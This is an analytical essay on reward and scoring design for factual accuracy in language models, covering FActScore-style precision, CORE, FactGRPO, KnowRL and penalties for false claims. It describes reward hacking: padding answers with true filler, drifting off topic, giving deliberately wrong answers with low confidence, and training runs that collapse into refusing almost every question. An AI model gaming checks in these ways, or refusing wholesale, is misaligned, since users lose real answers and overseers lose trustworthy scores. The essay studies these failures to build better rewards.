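Suppose someone asks for a biography of a little-known painter, and the model has ten candidate claims whose chances of being true are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the checker makes no mistakes. The table gives the average score if the model adds claims in order, starting with the most likely to be true. It also covers S/(1+T), a version of precision used in a training reward discussed below.

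| Claims in the answer | Supported claims S | S/T | S/(1+T) | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 surest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.17 |
| 2 surest | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.633 | 0.32 |
| 4 surest | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.51 |
| 5 surest | 4.30 | 0.86 | 0.717 | 0.57 |
| 8 surest | 5.80 | 0.73 | 0.644 | 0.64 |
| All 10 | 6.30 | 0.63 | 0.573 | 0.63 |
| 10 filler claims and nothing else | 10 | 1.00 | 0.909 | 1.00 |

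The count of supported claims is highest with all ten, because even a claim with a 20% chance of being true adds something on average. Precision is highest with only the surest one or two. S/(1+T) peaks at four claims. The extra 1 acts like a false claim included in every answer, and its effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. Adding a claim raises S/(1+T) only if the claim's chance of being true is above the current score. The fifth claim has a chance of 0.7, just below the four-claim score of 0.72, so adding it lowers the score.

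F1@10 penalizes errors less. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T+K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true exceeds half the current score. The highest-scoring answer here contains eight claims, including one that is more likely to be false than true.

Filler alone outscores all of these answers. Ten certain but empty claims, such as "the painter was a person" and "she made paintings", score 0.91 on S/(1+T) and 1.0 on both precision and F1@10. Filler can also offset false claims. The answer with all ten candidates contains 3.7 false claims on average and scores 0.573 on S/(1+T). Adding six filler claims raises its score to 12.3/17, or about 0.724, slightly more than the careful answer with four claims.

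Filler also reduces the reward for adding real information. Once an answer has ten filler claims, adding the two surest candidates still raises S/(1+T) slightly, to 0.915, but adding the claim with a 90% chance of being true now lowers it. On F1@10, the model scores highest by leaving out all the real candidates, because the filler has already reached the target and any uncertain claim can only reduce precision. A fixed penalty for each false claim would keep filler from reducing the reward for real information, but it would not penalize filler, because filler is true.

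### Removing obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can learn to pad. They wrote two kinds of deliberately poor biography by hand for five people. One kind consisted of obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts and listed alternatives where the truth was uncertain. They used these as examples for Mistral 7B to generate more, then fine-tuned both Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to write in the same way.

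| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. It did worse with repetition, probably because that requires getting at least one fact about the person right first.

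CORE is a filter between the splitting step and the check. It starts from a list of "bleached" claims that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A trained model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is, given the bleached claims, and the filter gives that claim a weight of −log(probability). With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of about 3.

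The program then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, under three restrictions. No chosen claim may follow from another, none may follow from a bleached claim, and a minimum share must follow from the sentences they came from. Only the chosen claims go to the checker, so repeating "Biden is a human" ten times doesn't raise the score.

The weights also stop a model from getting credit for covering every possibility. If a model doesn't know how a coin landed, it might write "heads and tails". A splitter can turn this into two claims, one of which must be true, for a precision of 50%. CORE selects the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

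In another test, Jiang and colleagues took clean biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean originals, but this never happened when CORE was used.

The filter has drawbacks. When Jiang and colleagues used it with SAFE on medical questions, it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. It also relies on models to judge whether one claim follows from another. It gives a high weight to a specific, surprising fact about the wrong subject, because such a fact is neither obvious nor repeated. Jiang and colleagues offer an extra factor that removes irrelevant claims, but this reintroduces a model's judgement of relevance. They also did not train a model to maximise a CORE-adjusted score, so their results do not show whether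 the filter would hold up under such training.

### Putting the check into the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) encountered the off-topic version of the problem when they used VeriScore as a training reward. In an early experiment, they asked the model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

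Their solution was a reward with three terms:

r = S/(1+T) + a·log(1+S) + b·W.

The first term measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on about 3,000 example answers and then with a variant of GRPO on about 4,000 questions. They had to speed up VeriScore, cutting the average time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. They then tested several versions of the reward on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

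| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
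| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with precision and detail has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but by far the lowest win rate. A developer who looked only at the claim check would have chosen one of the least helpful models. Chen and colleagues found that its answers included added statements that were correct but general and less relevant to the question.

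Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate by about 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model and reported gains of 23.1 points in precision and 23% more supported claims. The main model has no separate detail term, but S/(1+T) is already slightly higher for more detailed answers. At a fixed precision P, going from 10 claims to 30 raises S/(1+T) from 0.91P to 0.97P.

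These are large gains, and Chen and colleagues took some care not to grade the model with the training signal. For the final test, they used the original VeriScore instead of their faster version, and a different judge for helpfulness. But every measurement comes from an automatic grader, and no person checked the answers.

Penalising length is another way to discourage padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a penalty for excessively long or redundant answers. Such a penalty deducts points for filler, but it deducts just as many for a useful sentence of the same length.

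### An independent reproduction

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as far as the published code and data allowed. None of the five fully reproduced its published results. FLAME, for example, improved factual precision, but its helpfulness win rate was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%. The released FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from, but the version Amatya and colleagues retrained scored 2.6 points lower.

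They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and compared them using the same questions and checker. Two of the methods, KnowRL and FAITH, reward short answers and give some credit for abstaining. The table shows the results for about 490 biographies. The last column gives precision after removing claims that a language model labelled irrelevant.

| Method | Basis of the reward | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision after filter |
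|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | Precision | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | F1@100 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | S/(1+T) and relevance | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
| FAITH | Correct short answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

None of the methods made a substantial improvement. FAITH had the highest precision because it gave one-word answers, which contained fewer than one claim on average. Precision rewards such short answers in the ten-claim example, but FAITH's reward probably did not cause them. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copied short answers to quiz-style questions, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and the average stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning.

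FactGRPO had the only other significant gain. After the relevance filter, its F1@20 on biographies was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, but the difference was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed K from 20 to 23.

They also found that FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. In one example, the model was asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It said it might not have any information on him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on S/(1+T) and 0 for relevance. Other answers moved from a humorist called Shaolin to the Shaolin Temple, and from Rangi Te Kanawa to the singer Kiri Te Kanawa.

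The formula makes this almost inevitable when the model knows little about the subject. An answer that only admitted ignorance would contain no claims and score 0 on S/(1+T). An honest attempt with three supported claims out of ten would score 3/11, or 0.27, and at most 0.37 with the relevance bonus. Both are far below 0.93. The bonus can change which of two answers scores higher when their precision is similar, but it is too small to close a gap this large. It may therefore work well for familiar subjects and fail for obscure ones, which would explain why Amatya and colleagues describe a problem while Chen and colleagues measured an improvement.

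The examples come from a first run in which Amatya and colleagues left the relevance term out of training. They repeated the run with the term and found no measurable benefit. The judge preferred the model's answer in only about a third of cases, so the term added about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. The reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

The results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but it is less clear that training taught the model to exploit this by writing more of it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36 to 46% range for the methods that give long answers. The relevance filter lowered precision for all of these methods and for the untrained model, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests. FactGRPO had the smallest drop on biographies and the largest on Alpaca-Fact.

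The short training may explain this. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training length, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. A policy that has hardly learned to raise its reward cannot show much reward hacking or much of the published gain. The shared comparison also used a single model with 8 billion parameters and one training run per method. So the failure to reproduce Chen and colleagues' result is only weak evidence against their method.

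### Would a more accurate checker help?

Amatya and colleagues also tested the checker. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, in equal numbers from the untrained model and the five trained ones, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so VeriScore probably underestimates precision.

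Filler claims pass the checker because they are true and easy to confirm, so a more accurate checker would pass them too. Greater accuracy would mainly help claims that are true but hard to verify, making specific information less risky to include.

Relevance is harder to judge. The annotators agreed with 99% of the language model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. The filter removes many claims that belong in the answer, so Amatya and colleagues treat the drops of 4 to 15 points as an upper bound. A reward based on this filter would discourage filler, but it would also discourage much relevant detail.

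For biographies, the choice of evidence has an even larger effect than the filter. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers. FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the untrained model to above it. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so many of the "unsupported" claims were probably just missing from the article.

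Smaller scoring choices also affect the results. Changing K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when answers without claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues left those answers out. Repeated runs can also differ, since running VeriScore twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

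## How large must the penalty for a false claim be?

Unlike factual precision and F1@K, a fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for every false claim, however much filler surrounds it. Each claim the checker judges true scores one point, each claim it judges false scores −λ, and each claim the model leaves out scores 0. The right λ depends on how much harm a false claim does and on how often the checker is wrong.

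### The break-even chance

Suppose the checker makes no mistakes and a claim has probability p of being true. Its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive only if p > λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a claim is worth making if it is more likely to be true than false. With a penalty of 4, its chance of being true has to exceed 0.8. This threshold is the same whatever else the answer contains.

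The table applies the rule to the ten candidate claims about the painter. It leaves out claims exactly at the threshold, which don't change the expected score.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Claims worth making | False claims among them, on average | Expected score | Score with ten filler claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
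| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 4 removes 0.9 false claims on average, but also 2.1 true ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. If one false claim does as much harm as four true claims do good, λ should be 4.

Ten filler claims add ten points at every λ, and a higher penalty increases filler's advantage over claims that might be false. On average, a filler claim earns 0.1 points more than a claim with a 90% chance of being true when λ is 0, and 0.5 points more when λ is 4. If an answer has room for only ten claims, ten filler claims score highest on average whatever the penalty.

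Subtracting a fixed number of points for every claim doesn't help either. Filler still raises the score if the deduction is less than one point, and no claim raises it if the deduction is one point or more. Any score that depends only on whether each claim is true has the same problem, because no claim can do better than one that is certain to pass. Discouraging only filler requires other information, such as whether a claim is relevant or tells the reader anything new.

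### When the checker makes mistakes

The derivation below is original arithmetic, not a published result, and the error rates in the first table are invented for illustration. Suppose the checker flags a false claim with probability d and a true claim with probability f. A flagged claim loses λ points and any other claim earns one. The expected scores are then

- 1 − d(1 + λ) for a false claim, and
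- 1 − f(1 + λ) for a true claim.

Fabricating a claim therefore lowers the expected score only if d exceeds 1/(1 + λ), and making a true claim raises it only if f is below 1/(1 + λ). Both conditions hold when λ is between 1/d − 1 and 1/f − 1.

| Checker | d | f | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 to 9 |
| Strict: flags everything it cannot confirm | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 2.3 |
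| Lenient: flags only what it can refute | 0.10 | 0.01 | 9 to 99 |

With the fairly accurate checker and a penalty of 4, a fabricated claim loses 3 points on average and a true one earns 0.5. If the penalty is 0.2, the fabricated claim earns 0.04 points, so the model gains slightly by inventing facts. If the penalty is 10, the true claim loses 0.1 points and the model does best by saying nothing. No single penalty works for both the strict and the lenient checker, so a developer who copies λ from another project without copying its checker could reward fabrication or silence.

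Most of the model's claims are neither certain nor invented. A claim with probability p of being true is worth making if

p > (d − 1/(1 + λ)) / (d − f),

provided that d is larger than f. For the fairly accurate checker, the threshold is 0.43 when λ is 1, instead of 0.5, and 0.86 when λ is 4, instead of 0.8. Checker errors can therefore make a model bolder or more cautious, depending on the penalty. They also weaken the incentive to give real information. With λ at 4, the three surest claims about the painter earn 0.8 points in total instead of 2.0.

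Real checkers can leave a narrow range for λ. If VeriScore accepts half of all claims, the error rates that Amatya and colleagues found imply that d is about 0.96 and f about 0.27, so λ would have to stay below 2.8. A penalty of 4 would discourage even claims that are certain to be true.

These are averages, and a model in training can learn where the checker is weak. Suppose the fairly accurate checker catches only 10% of invented quotations from out-of-print books. With λ at 4, those quotations earn 0.5 points each on average, even though most other fabrications lose points. The checker's error rate also varies among true claims. It will rarely flag "the painter was a person", but it may often flag a true detail from a local newspaper. A large penalty can therefore push a model from true, specific facts towards filler.

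One way to widen the range is to score a claim zero when the checker can't settle it. Suppose the checker accepts 2% of fabrications and refutes 10%, while it accepts 60% of true claims and refutes 1%. Any λ between 0.2 and 60 then satisfies both conditions. The drawback is that low penalties deter fabrication only weakly, since a fabrication loses just 0.08 points on average when λ is 1.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

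Most benchmarks have no penalty for a false claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. On average, guessing on 365 such questions earns one point and produces 364 false statements, whereas admitting ignorance earns nothing.

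Kalai and colleagues prove this in general for binary graders. Whatever the model believes about the correct answer, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero. Abstaining scores zero, so it is never the best choice. In the break-even rule, λ is 0, so the threshold is also 0.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. The model is told to give 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors, so WildBench may also favour guessing.

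*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.09 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, the score of a program that always says "I don't know".

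GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

Grading explains why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues say the guessing starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They show that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

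This part of the theory doesn't explain fabricated citations very well. Published works usually appear in many places, so the rule alone would predict few errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and include it in the question. The model learns that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the break-even rule in reverse, since a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t) makes λ/(1 + λ) equal to t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

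Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. A test-taker who gets 75% credit for a blank should answer only when more than 75% sure. Penalties for errors have a long history in human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to this old idea. The first is to tell the model the penalty. How much an error matters depends on the situation, and a wrong acronym usually matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model that is told the penalty can adjust and do well under all of them, instead of being too cautious for some penalties and too bold for others. The second is to change the scoring of well-known benchmarks, because developers give less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

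To test the incentives, Kalai and colleagues used a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it outputs "I don't know". The table shows average scores with and without this consistency check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
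| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The consistency check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject it. But it raises every model's penalised score, even when the model doesn't know about the penalty, so scoring with the penalty is enough to make the check worthwhile. Telling the models about the penalty has a separate benefit, because they then hold back more on their own. This raises Grok 4's penalised score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22.

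Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helps when the question states that errors carry no penalty. In that case, though, the second step picks the better of the two answers and never abstains, so the result doesn't show that the same technique helps both with and without a penalty.

The models also remained overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they had been given the rule. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

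### Objections to a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A company could put one in the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation, but somebody still has to choose it. A model can do well at every stated threshold and still guess too much when nobody states one.

Long answers are harder to fit into the scheme. The 2025 paper suggests treating a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though it notes that considering degrees of error would be natural. In the painter example, if the claims' errors are independent, an answer with the three surest claims has an 81% chance of being entirely true, while an answer with only the surest claim has a 95% chance. Both earn the same single point if true, so the rule rewards saying as little as possible. Scoring each claim separately fixes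 this but rewards filler again.

A different objection is that no scoring rule can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, replies that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible if Xu and colleagues count every mismatch as a hallucination, including "I don't know" where an answer exists, since a model could then avoid false statements by abstaining and still not match the ground truth.

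Grading may also be only one of several causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to human raters, who tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and a new benchmark score would not change their ratings. In Naboulsi's study of fabricated citations, most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models received any reward. Changing benchmark scores would affect which models and methods developers choose but would influence these other causes only indirectly, so I expect it to help without solving the problem.

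The rule also assumes that the model can estimate its own chances of being right. At a threshold of 0.8, a model that is 90% sure of claims that are true only 60% of the time will make them and lose an average of one point on each. Training could correct this in principle, but *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports early experiments in which refusals hardly changed with the stated threshold.

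### Scoring the model's confidence

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold in advance by asking the model to give each claim a confidence c, between 0 and 1. Readers can then ignore claims below a level they choose. This requires a scoring rule that gives the model its best expected score when it reports its confidence honestly.

Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and as strictly proper if no other report does equally well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised these rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and researchers in the 1970s developed them for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics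 and psychology.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A claim stated with confidence c loses (1 − c)² if it is true and c² if it is false. If the model believes that the claim has probability p of being true, its expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = p, so only an honest report of confidence minimizes the expected loss. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

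The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. For a claim stated with confidence c, the penalty is −ln(c) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false. This score differs from the Brier score mainly at extreme confidence. A false claim stated with 99% confidence receives a penalty of about 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum penalty.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a claim made with confidence c earns c points if it is true and 1 − c if it is false. When the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, reporting a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.58 points on average, but reporting certainty earns 0.70. A model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

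Proper scoring is closely related to stated thresholds. Wu and colleagues imagine that the model gives one confidence and then answers at every threshold below it and abstains at every threshold above it. They rescale the rewards so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1, which leaves the break-even point at t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives

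y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is one point for being correct, minus the Brier loss.

### Honest confidence doesn't decide what to say

The Brier proof assumes a fixed claim and covers only the choice of confidence, but a language model also chooses the claim. With honest confidence, the expected loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the claim is true. This loss is zero when the claim is certainly true or certainly false, so the model can get a perfect Brier score by writing "the painter was a person" with 100% confidence, or "she was born on the Moon" with 0% confidence.

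*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy confidence reward hacking, where a model deliberately answers wrongly or abstains with low confidence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error.

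The extra point for correctness in Wu and colleagues' formula removes the incentive to be wrong. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same reward and credits it to Damani and colleagues. It explains that the Brier score works because its losses are bounded, whereas unbounded logarithmic losses can make a deliberately wrong answer attractive.

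Whether a reward is safe from deliberate errors depends on whether the expected reward for honest confidence rises with the chance of being right. Bounded losses do not guarantee this. If a correct answer earns one point on top of the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence gets about 0. The Brier loss is bounded, but if it counts double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, which is also worse than a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier version is safe only if the weight on the loss is at most 1. They also give a safe reward with unbounded losses, which is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

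None of this determines how many claims a model should make. If it gives honest confidences for all ten candidate claims about the painter and earns the combined reward on each, it gets about 4.6 points in total, including 0.04 from the claim with only a 20% chance of being true. Every claim with any chance of being true raises the total, and ten filler claims add ten points. Averaging the Brier loss per claim doesn't prevent padding either. The average for the ten candidates is 0.17, and adding ten filler claims halves it without improving any of the original confidences.

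A developer could discourage unlikely claims by subtracting a fixed number of points for every claim, true or false. With the combined reward, a deduction of 0.25 makes a claim worth stating only if its chance of being true exceeds 0.5, and a deduction of 0.64 raises that threshold to 0.8. Choosing the deduction is another form of choosing λ. Filler still earns 0.75 points per claim with the smaller deduction and 0.36 with the larger one.

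## What do models do when training penalises false claims?

In most published training runs, penalising wrong answers makes a model refuse more often, but only sometimes makes it right more often. In some runs, the model ends up refusing almost everything. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with one correct answer, where a grader can label each response as right, wrong or an abstention.

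### A reward for admitting ignorance

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A right answer scored 2 points, an explicit refusal 1, and a wrong answer −1. Under these scores alone, an answer with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so answering beats refusing only if p is above 2/3. The reward also included a term for format and a term for the share of facts in the reasoning that a checker found supported.

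The table shows results on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The share of right answers is 100% minus the published shares of wrong answers and refusals.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.7% → 1.7% | 78.0% → 57.7% | 20.3% → 40.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | 2.3% → 2.0% | 76.3% → 60.3% | 21.3% → 37.7% |

The DeepSeek model got five questions right both before and after training. Some of its wrong answers became refusals, which is useful. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.1% to 2.8% because refusals don't count as attempts.

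Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned the limits of its knowledge. These results are weak evidence for that, because a model that refused a quarter of its former attempts at random would have lost only one or two of its five right answers. The trained model also still attempted far too many questions to maximise its reward. It attempted 59% of them and got almost all of those wrong, averaging about −0.9 points per attempt, when a refusal would have earned 1.

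Most of the change came from scoring the final answer. Without the term for supported facts, the DeepSeek model's share of wrong answers was 60.7%, compared with 57.7% for the full reward. When a refusal lost 1 point, the same as a wrong answer, refusals rose early in training and then fell, and the share of wrong answers ended at 78.7%. Ren and colleagues call this reward hacking, but under that rule any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than a refusal, so the model learned the behaviour that the reward favoured.

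### Refusing everything or nothing

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL five times in its original setting. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the warm-up, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001, but their released code uses 0.0001.

| Settings | Warm-up | Refusals, first fifth of training | Refusals, last fifth |
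|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Paper | No | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| Paper, with a bug in the fact check repaired | No | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| Released code | No | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| Released code | Yes | 0.9% | 98.4% |

The warm-up was therefore necessary to avoid collapse in these runs, but not sufficient. Amatya and colleagues point to the 2/3 threshold, because a model that rarely has that high a chance of being right earns more by refusing.

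The stable run didn't learn when to refuse either. The warm-up had already cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a test of 300 questions, and GRPO can reinforce only the responses that a model produces during training, so there were few refusals to reward. The scarcity of refusals and the lower learning rate probably also explain why this run didn't collapse.

Amatya and colleagues then used 500 SimpleQA questions to test the model that Ren and colleagues had released. It refused 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for the original model, and gave two right answers instead of nine. Its accuracy on attempted questions was higher, at 5.71% compared with 2.00%, but it attempted only 35 questions, and one fewer right answer would have lowered the figure to 2.9%. The released model also refused more than twice as often as the one in Ren and colleagues' table, so the two may come from different training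 runs.

Refusing this often may still be the better behaviour. The released model gave about 407 fewer wrong answers and seven fewer right ones, which is an improvement unless a wrong answer does almost no harm. The accuracy score is misleading because it makes this caution look like knowledge.

### Which accuracy?

In the shared comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the results depend heavily on how accuracy is defined. The comparison included 1,000 SimpleQA questions as well as the biographies and other long answers. The last column shows their results with 1 point deducted per error and 0 given for abstaining.

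| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | −120 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% | −85 |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% | −123 |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% | −114 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | −482 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | −902 |

FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions rose by 3.4 points because it declined 39 more questions, which removed 37 wrong answers and two right ones. Its overall accuracy stayed flat. This is an improvement for readers who prefer no answer to a false one, but each model attempted fewer than 200 questions, so the 3.4-point rise could easily be chance.

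FactGRPO has the highest overall accuracy, so it would rank first on an ordinary leaderboard, but it makes more than three times as many errors as the untrained model. All of the methods score below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question.

Abstaining more doesn't always make the remaining answers more reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO abstained on 36.8% of questions, compared with 10.8% for the untrained model. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 36.6%, down from 46.6%.

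### A neutral score for abstaining

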